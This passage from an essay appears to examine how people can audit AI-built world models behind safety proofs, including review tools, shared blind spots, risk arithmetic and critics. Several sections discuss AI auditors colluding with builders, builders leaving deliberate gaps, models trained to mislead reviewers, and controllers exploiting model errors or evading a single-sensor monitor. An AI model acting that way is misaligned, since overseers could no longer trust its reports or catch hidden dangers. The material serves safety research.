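So the engineer should judge specific cases as well as sentences. The assistant could describe a battery that starts cool, overheats after an hour and keeps running, and a program could confirm that the rule allows this. The engineer would see that this is wrong without trusting either translation.

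### Counterexamples that a person has to interpret

A counterexample is a sequence of events that obeys the model and breaks a requirement. An AI system can search for one by any method, because a simple program can then check each step.

*Alloy caught what we missed!*, a forum post, describes a team designing a software system that required cryptographic evidence for every decision to grant or revoke a permission. After several days of refining the rules in prose, the team modelled them in Alloy, a tool that searches for counterexamples. Alloy immediately showed that nothing kept the evidence for different kinds of decision separate, a gap the team's own review had missed. This is only an anecdote, but people easily overlook this kind of flaw in a text that reads well.

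Auditors still have to decide whether a counterexample could happen in the real world. In September 2026, Ink & Switch, a research lab that takes part in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, published a set of models of a company that delivers liquid nitrogen to factories by road. In one version, the company sends more after a factory has used 8 units. The rule doesn't count nitrogen that boils away, so the tank can run dry before the factory has used 8 units. The factory then stops, uses no more nitrogen, and never triggers another delivery.

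An auditor might dismiss this as a quirk, because that version of the model has no clock and puts no limit on how fast the nitrogen boils away. In a later version, a customer uses 0.8 units an hour and only 0.16 boil away. But someone who knows the business might remember that factories close for holidays. At that boil-off rate, a tank with 42 units, the starting level in the model, would be empty after 262 hours, or about 11 days, even if no one used any.

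### An impossible delivery

The surprising events that some of the AI modellers in the 2022 design would look for don't have to break any requirement. One way to search is to look for an event *e* that makes this ratio large:

*P*(*e* in the model) ÷ *P*(*e* according to someone who knows the subject)

An AI system can estimate the lower term from its general knowledge and leave the final judgement to an expert. If the estimate is bad, the expert will see some boring events, but nobody will approve anything false as a result.

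The nitrogen models contain a good example. Ink & Switch first gave the tanker's journey an exponential distribution with an average of six hours. The probability that the tanker arrives within *t* hours is then

1 − e^(−*t*/6)

For ten minutes, or a sixth of an hour, this comes to 2.7%, so under the model about one delivery in 37 would cross the country within ten minutes. A driver would spot the problem at once, even without knowing what an exponential distribution is. The model lacks a constraint that no journey can take less time than the road allows.

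This might look harmless, because slow deliveries are the ones that leave a tank empty. But suppose that the tank holds oxygen for a hospital, that the supplier has ten idle tankers, and that an AI controller wants to delay every delivery as long as possible. It could wait until only three hours' supply is left and then send all ten. The probability that none arrives in time is

(e^(−3/6))¹⁰ = e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.7%

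so in the model this plan works more than 99% of the time. If the fastest possible journey takes five hours, the hospital always runs out. A proof based on the model would be valid, and one absurd ten-minute delivery would have been enough to expose the error.

Ink & Switch note that journey times need a minimum and a limited spread. In their final version, each tanker draws its journey time from a lognormal distribution, which clusters around a typical value, then counts it down. This is far better, but a lognormal distribution has no strict minimum. With a median of six hours and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the logarithm, about one trip in 3,800 would still take less than three hours. If the hospital is 400 kilometres away, a loaded tanker would have to average over 133 kilometres an hour to make such a trip. The controller's plan would now fail almost every time even in the model, but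 an auditor might never see the remaining impossible trips, because they are rarer and look less absurd.

Surprising events can also reveal that a variable is missing. The first battery model can't represent overheating, but it can produce a week in which a battery in a closed cupboard charges and discharges at full power every hour and nothing goes wrong. A battery engineer who saw that week would wonder why the battery didn't overheat.

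Simulation engineers have used a related test since at least 1980, when Lee Schruben proposed mixing records from a real system with records from its simulation and asking experts to tell them apart. If they can, their reasons show what the simulation lacks. For rare disasters, there may be no real records to mix in.

The search in the 2022 design finds events that the model allows but should forbid. Events that the model wrongly forbids are often a greater threat to a safety proof, because the proof does not cover them. In the lockdown example, the demand module never allowed demand to differ from the forecast by more than 4%, so no search of the model could have found a difference of 15%. An assistant could look for such gaps by collecting unusual events from newspapers and history books and using a program to check whether the model permits them. The model would fail this check for spring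 2020. An expert would still have to decide which of the other events the model forbids are real possibilities.

### Choosing what to read, and finding where it came from

An assistant can also rank the parts of the model by how much the safety result depends on them, so that experts can read the most influential parts first. The simplest method is to change each number slightly and measure how much the result changes. For example, the battery's cells settle 0.8*u*²/*k* degrees above the air temperature, where *u* is the power. Increasing the power by 10% increases this temperature difference by 21%, while increasing the heating term by 10% increases it by only 10%. Based on this ranking, an auditor would check the power limit before the heating term.

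This method can miss numbers that matter only beyond some threshold. Raising the demand module's limit from 4% to 4.4% changes nothing in the safety proof, so the limit would rank near the bottom. A better program would calculate how far each number can move before the proof fails. Here the limit can rise to 5%, but the auditor needs to know about lockdowns and storms to judge whether demand could ever differ from the forecast by more than that. Neither ranking includes factors that the model omits.

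Auditors will want to know who or what entered the most important numbers. *Tenfold*, Ink & Switch's tenth-anniversary notebook, shows an earlier tool in which an AI system's edits to a document arrive on a separate branch. A person sees what would change and accepts some or all of it, and the history still shows which edits came from the AI system. Ammann wants world models to keep this kind of record too, including failed attempts.

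A record of sources is useful only if somebody checks them. Another of Ink & Switch's published models describes a fleet of lorries and cites EU Regulation 561/2006 for a limit of nine hours of continuous driving. But nine hours is the regulation's normal limit for a whole day's driving, and drivers must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. One of the model's routes is 420 kilometres of motorway, which takes a lorry about five hours, so the driver would have to take the break. The mistake makes little difference in a demonstration, but it shows how believable a wrong number can look with a source beside it. An AI system could have found the mistake and quoted the two relevant articles of the regulation, and a person could have confirmed it in a few minutes.

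### What ARIA is building

ARIA made tools for this work a separate part of the Safeguarded AI programme. Its February 2025 call for proposals offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for these tools and the database behind them. The intended uses included helping experts audit and edit scientific models, update them after counterexamples, and spot-check examples of what a proven system would do.

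In the 2026 thesis, Ammann asks for tools that reveal "edge cases, counterexamples, hidden assumptions" and direct people's attention to where the work most needs it. The tools are meant to let her small human team "steer, audit, and trust" the work of its fleet of AI agents. She assumes the agents can help without people trusting them blindly, but says it is an open question how much the benefits depend on the agents being reliable and aligned with what people want.

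HASH, a British software company, leads this part of the programme. It also works on supply chains for medicines, and interviewed more than 80 people in the industry for that work. In an interview published by ARIA, *HASH* (2026), two of the company's leaders say that a supply chain that looks like ten steps may turn out to have 50 steps and 20 branches. They say that most of the important facts are in people's heads, not in documents. Colleagues can also take a long time to discover that they mean completely different things by "model" or "specification".

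The most usable tool so far is Petrinaut, HASH's free program for drawing and simulating Petri nets. The nitrogen and lorry models use an extended version of Petri nets. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed the extension at a Dutch aerospace laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to measure by testing.

HASH's *Text-to-simulation* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Petrinaut that interviews an expert in plain language and then builds the model. If the expert is unsure, the assistant can make an educated guess. It also reads the editor's error messages and corrects code that doesn't compile. The expert can then run the simulation, or check and approve the diagram.

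This is close to what an auditor needs, but the ten-minute delivery would pass the automatic check, because an exponential distribution compiles. The diagram would not reveal it either if the journey times were in the code behind an arrow. The guesses matter even more, and an auditor would need a list of them to tell the numbers an AI system made up from those an expert supplied.

HASH is also developing *Brunch*, which interviews people about what they want and turns their answers into a specification. The company calls it immature and does not yet recommend using it. *Introducing GAIOS* describes a shared workspace that the lab Ink & Switch is building for the programme. In *collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding ai*, its page on the donor-funding website Manifund, the lab says that failing to reach all of the programme's goals is "the likely outcome", but it expects its open-source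 components to be useful anyway.

By late 2026, people could build and run small models with an AI assistant, but nobody had published a test of whether these tools help auditors find errors. ARIA did not ask for such a test in its call, and said it would judge the tools by reviews from their users, the other teams in the programme. Such reviews can show whether people like a tool, but not whether it helps them find errors. People liked reading temporal logic in English, for example, but it made them no more accurate.

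### Do people review better with AI help?

The most encouraging evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every X-ray. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to this standard reading or to a method in which an AI program scored each X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the riskiest X-rays, and one read the rest. In an earlier report from the trial, radiologists using the AI program did 44% less reading and detected more cancers.

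The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, included cancers that the readers had missed and doctors later diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other. So the AI program saved a lot of work without making the screening worse. It did this by ranking what people should read, which is also one of the jobs proposed for an audit assistant.

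However, developers can train such a program on large numbers of scans from women whose later health they know. An assistant for world models would have no comparable collection of models with known errors. Breast scans also resemble one another much more than a cooling law resembles a forecast of electricity demand.

Results for code review are less impressive. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed programs, sometimes starting from an AI-written review. They accepted most of the problems the AI had listed, but searched less outside the places it had pointed to. They reported more minor problems than experts working alone, but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

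That would be bad for an audit, because attention is the main thing an auditor contributes. If an assistant marks the twenty strangest lines in a module, the expert may stop looking for what the module leaves out.

Wrong advice can do more direct harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Those who got correct AI suggestions for six cases scored 85%, while those who got deliberately wrong suggestions for three of the six scored 73%. The trial was small, but the training did not fully protect the doctors from wrong advice.

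People may not notice that they need to be careful when an AI assistant helps them. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve logic problems with ChatGPT. The participants scored about three points higher than people normally do on the same 20 questions, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. An auditor's confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether the assistance worked.

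Whether people trust an AI assistant appropriately seems to depend on the kind of help it gives. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check factual claims with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and an explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. For a cooling rate, the assistant should perhaps show the survey and the relevant sentence and leave the conclusion to the engineer.

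Much of this work follows a 2024 OpenAI experiment, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, in which McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT, partly by having people insert bugs for it to find. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many bugs. The human reviewers mainly helped by removing false alarms, which is useful but doesn't help with errors the critic misses.

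### What if the auditor has the builder's blind spots?

AI auditors may overlook the same errors as the AI systems that wrote the model. If a builder leaves out heat because the papers it learned from rarely mention batteries in cupboards, an auditor that learned from the same papers may not notice the omission. The builder has presumably already removed the errors it could recognise, so those that remain are the ones a similar auditor is most likely to overlook. A test with errors that people planted could therefore make the auditor look much better than it is.

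*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

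This greatly limits what extra auditors can add. Suppose a world model has 1,000 flaws and each of two AI auditors misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, about 10 flaws escape both. If half of each auditor's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 53 escape both. Adding more auditors with the same blind spot can't reduce this number below 50.

The builder might also mislead the auditor without intending to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models in the usual way, by rewarding answers that people approved. The models became better at convincing people without becoming better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and by 18 for programming problems. An AI builder that learns from auditors' approvals has the same incentive to write convincing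 explanations.

A builder with aims of its own could deliberately leave a gap to use later. If the auditor is a copy of the builder, it might recognise the gap and not report it.

### Other systems, checkable findings and spot checks

One reply is to use auditors that differ from the builder, which helps to some extent. Litvak's AI reviewers together caught more planted errors than the best one alone, but they all missed the same few omissions. People who work separately share blind spots too. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification and ran each program a million times. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

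Using different methods and sources of evidence probably helps more than using a different company's AI model. For example, checking that the energy balances and measuring the temperature in the cupboard don't depend on what anyone has read about batteries.

*AI Control* (Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) suggests ways to use an auditor that may be colluding with the builder. One is to have a weaker but more trustworthy model pick out suspicious work for people to inspect. Another is to plant known flaws in the work the untrusted auditor examines. If the auditor can't tell planted flaws from others, it risks being caught whenever it stays silent about one. In a world model, the planted claims would have to look like errors the builder might make, and nobody knows exactly what those are.

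Another reply is to rely only on findings that a person or a simple program can verify. A counterexample, or a quotation from a regulation that contradicts the model, is good evidence no matter who produced it. A dishonest assistant can still hide errors or waste people's time with false alarms, but it can't make a false finding pass the check.

The rule doesn't cover reports that there is nothing to find. If an assistant reports no surprising events after a month of searching, the model may be good, or the assistant may be bad at searching or unwilling to share what it found. For some narrow questions, such as whether any allowed sequence of events empties the tank, the assistant can provide a certificate that no counterexample exists, and a proof checker can check it. It can't provide one for the claim that no battery expert would find anything missing. The safe policy is to give no weight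 to an assistant's uncertified report that it found nothing, but the studies of overconfidence suggest that people would find this hard.

Random human checks are the best protection against a builder that prepares for its audit, as long as people choose the sample after the builder has finished, without input from the AI systems. The reader should also record an opinion before seeing the AI auditor's, since the code reviewers in the 2025 experiment let the AI system determine where they looked. How much a project can infer statistically from such a sample depends on how many of the flaws in it the readers notice. Random sampling also does little to find omissions.

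These checks might also keep experts in practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the difference, since the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial. But if auditors lose skill in this way, human spot checks would become less reliable just as the project came to depend on them.

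### An explanation can be clear and still leave the reader ignorant

davidad's own warning was that reading a language model's output can't replace understanding the formal text, because such output is often untrue. Models have become more accurate since 2022, but even true explanations may not be enough. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming tool, some of them with an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. Those who had asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had mostly let it do the work.

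So people can learn from an assistant, but a project can't assume that they have. It could set up its version-control system to accept a battery engineer's approval only after they correctly answer a question that requires understanding the temperature law, such as how hot the cells get if the battery runs at 3 kW for a week in a tight cupboard where the air stays at 36 °C. An engineer who had only read in a summary that the model now includes heat would probably not know that the answer is 60 °C, with no margin left.

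## How good must the audit be for a safety proof to rest on the model?

An engineer who passes that test understands the temperature law, but the law may still be wrong, and no audit can rule that out completely. The decision to rely on the proof should therefore depend on how likely the model is to contain an error after the audit, and how likely such an error is to lead to harm.

### The risk that a proof leaves out

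Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem in scientific safety reports. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. In the same way, a safety proof holds only if the world model is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. The total risk is

*P*(harm) = *P*(harm | adequate) × *P*(adequate) + *P*(harm | model error) × *P*(model error)

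The proof limits only *P*(harm | adequate). Suppose the proved limit is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a model error is 1%, and a model error leads to harm 10% of the time. The limit on the total probability of harm is then 0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 11 in 10,000, which is eleven times the proved limit. These inputs, like the others in the table, are illustrative.

| Case | Proved limit | Chance of model error | Chance of harm given error | Total risk |
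|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 11 in 10,000 |
| Proof ten times tighter | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 10 in 10,000 |
| Model error ten times less likely | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 2 in 10,000 |
| Harm after an error five times less likely | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 3 in 10,000 |

Improving the audit would reduce the total risk here far more than tightening the proof, which would hardly change it. To keep the total risk within twice the proved limit, the audit would have to leave at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of model error.

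Ord and his co-authors suspect that even a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic for a scientific argument. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. In their own example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. This rises to about one in a million once they allow a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist once put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. For practical purposes that is no more reassuring than 10⁻¹², because the chance of a flaw in the argument is far larger than either number.

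In general, a wrong model can make a system look too dangerous as easily as too safe. But when the proved risk is close to zero, the real risk can't be much lower.

Ord and colleagues divide the errors in an argument into those in its background theory, those in the model built on it, and those in the calculations. Their examples of calculation errors include a Mars probe that engineers lost in 1999 after two teams used different units. A proof checker nearly eliminates errors in calculation, but it does nothing about errors in the theory or the model. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low because he didn't know that radioactivity produces heat. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution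 of lithium-7. The fallout killed a fisherman. In both cases, experts left a source of energy out of the model, as the modellers of the first home battery did.

Some flaws turn out to be harmless. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York ran for five years on a safety report that relied too heavily on the Earth's survival as evidence. Even if most planets had been destroyed, any observers would be on one that survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument in 2005 and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The experts who had relied on the report missed this flaw, but they were right about the risk.

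### What a clean sample can establish

An obvious way to estimate the chance of model error is to read part of the model and see how many flaws turn up. Suppose that auditors choose *n* modules at random and find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all modules is flawed, the probability of a clean sample is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*pn*)

If a fraction *p* of the modules are flawed, the chance that *n* randomly sampled modules are all clean drops below 5% when *pn* is greater than about 3. If all *n* are clean, the auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the flaw rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 sampled modules, all clean.

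That limit assumes the auditors notice every flaw in the modules they check. If they catch only a share *d* of the flaws, the limit becomes 3/(*dn*). If they catch 30%, about what the *BMJ*'s reviewers managed, they need to check 100,000 modules without finding a flaw.

The 10,000-line modules in Section 4 are far too big for this, because a model of 10 million lines has only 1,000 of them. If the model instead consisted of a million ten-line modules, reading 100,000 of them would take 5,000 hours, or about three person-years, which a large project could easily manage.

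Unfortunately, the result isn't worth much. A flaw rate of 1 in 10,000 still allows 100 flawed modules. If the certificate for some controller depends on 2,000 modules, the chance that at least one of them is flawed could be as high as

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Not every flaw is a model error, but if these flaws were, the total risk would be about 180 in 10,000 instead of 11. Reducing the 18% to 1% would require a flaw rate of about 1 in 200,000. To show that the flaw rate is that low, auditors with the same detection rate would have to check two million modules without finding a flaw, which is twice as many as the model has.

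The sample would also have to be free of errors. In one study, experts found errors in 29% of the SNOMED CT concepts they checked, so the auditors' first sample would probably contain errors and be useful only for estimating how much work was left.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

Auditors can do better by reading all 2,000 modules on which the certificate depends. That is only 20,000 lines, or 100 hours per reader. Suppose that 20 of these modules are flawed, and that each reader independently has a 30% chance of catching any given flaw. After *r* readers, the expected number of remaining flaws is

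20 × 0.7ʳ

With 22 readers this is about 0.008, so the chance that any flaw remains is below 1%. The audit takes 2,200 hours in total. Mediocre reviewers are therefore good enough if there are many of them and they miss different things.

Now suppose that two of the 20 flaws concern how cells age, and that none of the readers knows anything about this. Each reader has a one in three chance of catching each of the other 18, so the average detection rate is still 30%. After 22 readers, the expected number of remaining flaws is

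2 + 18 × (2/3)²² ≈ 2.002

The audit costs the same and the reviewers look equally good on average, but the model is certainly flawed. If either flaw is a model error, the total risk in the first example rises from 0.11% to 10%. One specialist in old batteries who caught each flaw half the time would remove one of the two on average.

If the project tests its reviewers with planted errors, specialists from outside the team should therefore plant some of them.

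Ord and his co-authors likewise argue that a second argument reduces the chance of failure if it is independent of the first. They praise a 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for having several lines of defence. Several physical theories imply that any black holes the collider made would quickly decay. Black holes that didn't decay could be dangerous only if they rapidly lost their electric charge, and current physics suggests they couldn't. If they could, black holes capable of swallowing the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see.

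The authors still didn't think this settled the matter, because all the physical theories involved might be inadequate. For the home battery, the equivalent would be to derive the heating from the laws of electricity, measure it in real cupboards, and check fire brigades' records of battery fires. An engineer who has never thought about ageing could leave it out of the derivation, but the fire records would still include old batteries.

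### A planner looks for the errors

A random sample is equally likely to include any part of the model, but an AI system that uses the model to plan tends to pick plans that the model overrates. Suppose it can choose among 10,000 plans for running a home battery. The model is right about 9,999 of them, the best of which earns £2 a day. It is wrong about the other one, which earns £5 a day in the model but ruins the battery in reality. An auditor who tests 100 plans at random has a 1% chance of finding the bad one, while a planner that compares all 10,000 will always choose it because it has the highest predicted earnings.

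A safety proof blocks plans that are dangerous in the model. The remaining plans are either really safe or dangerous in ways the model omits. The dangerous ones may well be more profitable, because safety limits usually cost money and an error that hides the need for a limit lets the controller ignore it. In the first battery model, a controller can trade at 5 kW all day, whereas one that had to respect the temperature limit might have to keep to 3 kW.

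In that case, 10% is too low for the chance of harm given a model error. At 50%, the total risk in the first example would be 51 in 10,000.

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error. A policy trained inside a learned model can find places where the model predicts wrongly and earn high scores there that don't carry over to the real environment. Researchers call this model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the central weakness of this kind of training.

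*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether this is avoidable. Write *J*(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*(π) > *J*(π′) in the model, but *J*(π) < *J*(π′) in the world

The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, the model and the world rank some pair of policies in opposite order, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equal. The same holds among policies that are nearly the best. If the model and the world differ on which small changes to a policy are improvements, then somewhere a small change improves the policy in the model and makes it worse in the world.

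The reversal may be tiny, though, and the paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. It therefore also asks when no reversal can exceed a chosen size ε, both in the model and in the world. The answer is a "safe horizon", a limit on roughly how many steps ahead the planner may look:

*H* = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here δ is the largest error in the probability the model assigns to anything that could happen in the next step. Rewards run from 0 to 1 per step. If ε is 1, the maximum reward for one step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

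The planner can look 11 steps ahead if the model's error is at most one percentage point, and 101 steps ahead if the error is at most 1 in 10,000. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the horizon only about ninefold. Looking 1,000 steps ahead, which is six weeks for a battery controller that decides every hour, requires an error of about one in a million.

These are worst-case figures for reward, not for a safety specification, and real reversals may be much smaller. But the result assumes that the model and the world have the same finite set of states, so it does not cover a model that leaves out a variable such as temperature.

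In the best-known example, from 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent discovered ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting, so it did very well in the model but badly in the real game. Making the model more random gave the agent less to exploit and improved its real score, which is some support for building uncertainty into a world model.

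Exploitation doesn't always happen. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports little difference between predicted and actual rewards on the task of swinging a simulated two-part pendulum upright. Its planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, which probably explains the result. The comparison covers one task, in which the learned model happened to be accurate.

Auditors should do much of their reading after the planner has chosen a policy, because they can't know before then which errors it might be using. They also need to limit how many times the planner can try again after a rejection. Suppose that the auditors catch 90% of plans that exploit an error, and that the planner responds to each rejection with a plan that exploits a different error. The chance that at least one of ten such plans gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Fixing each error when it is found leaves fewer to exploit,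 but a few rejections in a row should make people doubt the model instead of asking for another plan.

### Do the critics show that the aim is infeasible?

Some critics think that no amount of auditing will make such proofs trustworthy. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that nobody has a proof that a drone can't crash, even though such a proof would be very valuable. Engineers did verify that bugs would not make the Perseverance lander's software fail on Mars, but their proof did not cover whether the lander would land safely. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

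His main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that proving its products harmless would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated a single, deliberately minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. There would also be no data to start the simulation from, since mapping a millionth of one brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

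Dickson doubts that AI will solve this soon, because it helps much more with proofs than with models and measurements. AI systems have since become far better at proofs, but proofs can't replace measurements of what a virus does to a person.

He also asks how a customer would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof is about. Someone would have to keep inspecting it, down to the circuits. Ammann raises the same question in the second Safeguarded AI thesis and lists it among the programme's open problems, since a regulator can't use a proof without good reason to believe that it applies to the system in question.

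A commenter on Dickson's article accuses him of attacking a stronger claim than the proponents make. The proponents suggested DNA machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is a much narrower goal. A machine that compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences doesn't need to simulate bodies. This reply is good but incomplete, because somebody still has to decide what belongs on the list, and a new pathogen won't be on it.

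Dickson also takes the proponents to be promising failure rates of zero, and would find rough estimates much more reasonable. Dalrymple actually asks for an upper limit on the probability of harm, so their positions are closer than they seem. But by the total-risk formula, even a rigorously proved limit becomes an estimate once people allow for model error. Dickson is right on that point, and people can easily forget it when the number is called a guarantee.

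In a forum discussion of davidad's plan, another critic called its aim "infeasible rigor" and thought that a less precise model, combined with tests in many simulated worlds, could give about 80% confidence, whereas davidad seemed to want more than 95%. If 80% were the chance that the model is adequate, and a model error led to harm 10% of the time, the total risk would be about 2%, roughly 200 times the proved limit in the first example. That risk would be unacceptable for a power grid that already works, but it might be an improvement for an AI system that someone would otherwise deploy without safeguards.

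### Narrow domains, monitors and time limits

The proponents' best answer is to choose problems for which a good audit is possible. In his thesis, Dalrymple looked for early applications that people already control by some other method and that are predictable in principle, so that small errors in the starting data don't ruin the forecast. He also wanted problems that come in many sizes, from trivial to barely manageable. An auditor could check the model of a ten-house grid completely, compare it with real houses, and then look for what changes at ten thousand. His candidates also include infectious diseases and robots that work around people, where these conditions would be much harder to meet.

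A second precaution is to use wide credal sets, which make the model more conservative. But Ord and colleagues warn that it is "not enough to make conservative estimates" using extreme values, because the background theory or the model's structure may also be wrong.

Monitoring a system while it runs can reduce another term in the formula, the chance that a model error leads to harm. The backup controller in Dalrymple's plan would perform less well than the main one but have stronger guarantees in more situations. For a home battery, it might switch the power off. If monitoring and the backup prevented four fifths of the harm, the chance of harm given an error would fall from 10% to 2%, and the total risk would fall from 11 to 3 in 10,000 (last row of the table).

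A monitor can also test the model before a serious accident happens. Ord and his co-authors suggest comparing a model's predictions of small, common accidents with what happens. Cells may go years without passing 60 °C, but if the model predicts that they pass 50 °C twice a month and they do so every week, people will know within a couple of months that something is wrong.

A monitor covers only what it measures, and a controller may find ways around it. If the only thermometer touches one cell, a controller could stay within the temperature limit by putting most of the load on the other cells. Optimizing for profit can produce this behavior even if nobody intends it.

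The last precaution is to limit how long the system may run. Dalrymple's thesis proposes guarantees over a finite period, and the safe-horizon result gives some theoretical support for short plans. A shorter deployment also leaves less time for events that the model omits. If such an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each day, the chance that it happens at least once is about 0.3% in a month and 31% in ten years.

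But renewing a one-month licence 120 times adds up to the same ten years. The time limit helps only if people learn something between renewals. They could do so with ageing batteries, because each month's temperatures would show whether the cells were getting hotter, but with a lockdown they would learn very little from 119 uneventful months.

### Averaging over many theories

The total-risk formula puts everything that could be wrong with the model into a single term, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. An alternative is to keep many models, usually called theories, and weight each by how plausible it is in the light of the data:

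*P*(harm) = Σ *P*(harm | theory) × *P*(theory | data)

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose an AI system called Scientist AI that works this way. It would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own. One part would generate theories, and another would use them to answer questions. When another AI system proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high.

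People could ask why the system had allowed a particular action and keep asking for more detail, as they might with a human scientist. They would not need to certify any one model as adequate. This questioning probably belongs at Level 2 on the scale in Section 1, below a full human audit.

Averaging theories can fail badly when the correct one is in the minority. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members all have theories that fit the data equally well, but only one member is right and nobody knows which. If they vote, the majority can overrule the only member who sees the danger.

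Suppose a theory that ignores heat has a probability of 90% and gives a 0.1% chance that a plan will damage the battery. Another theory, which includes heat, has a probability of 10% and gives a 30% chance. The weighted average is about 3%. If the system blocks only plans with a risk above 5%, it allows this one, even though the risk is 30% if heat matters.

The paper's solution is to use a cautious theory, the one with the largest value of

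*P*(theory | data) × *P*(harm | theory)

This is 0.0009 for the theory without heat and 0.03 for the theory with heat. The system therefore uses the theory with heat, estimates the risk at 30%, and blocks the plan. Bengio and colleagues prove that, given enough independent observations from the same source, the cautious theory's estimate will be at least as high as the true probability of harm.

Caution can also block a good plan. A theory with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, under which damage is certain, scores 0.001. That is still higher than the score for the theory without heat, so the plan could stay blocked until more data made the far-fetched theory less plausible. The proof also doesn't give a general figure for how much data is enough, and a controller that changes how people use their batteries will produce observations unlike those it learned from.

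An audit of such a system would look at how it defines harm, which theories it can consider and how much weight each starts with. It would also have to check the neural networks that approximate these sums, which are needed because nobody could compute the sums exactly for a large set of theories. There would be less to read than in a world model of ten million lines, but much of it would be harder to read.

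The result also depends on the true theory being in the set with a starting weight above zero. If every theory leaves out heat, their average does too, and more data only moves weight to the theories that fit the observations best.
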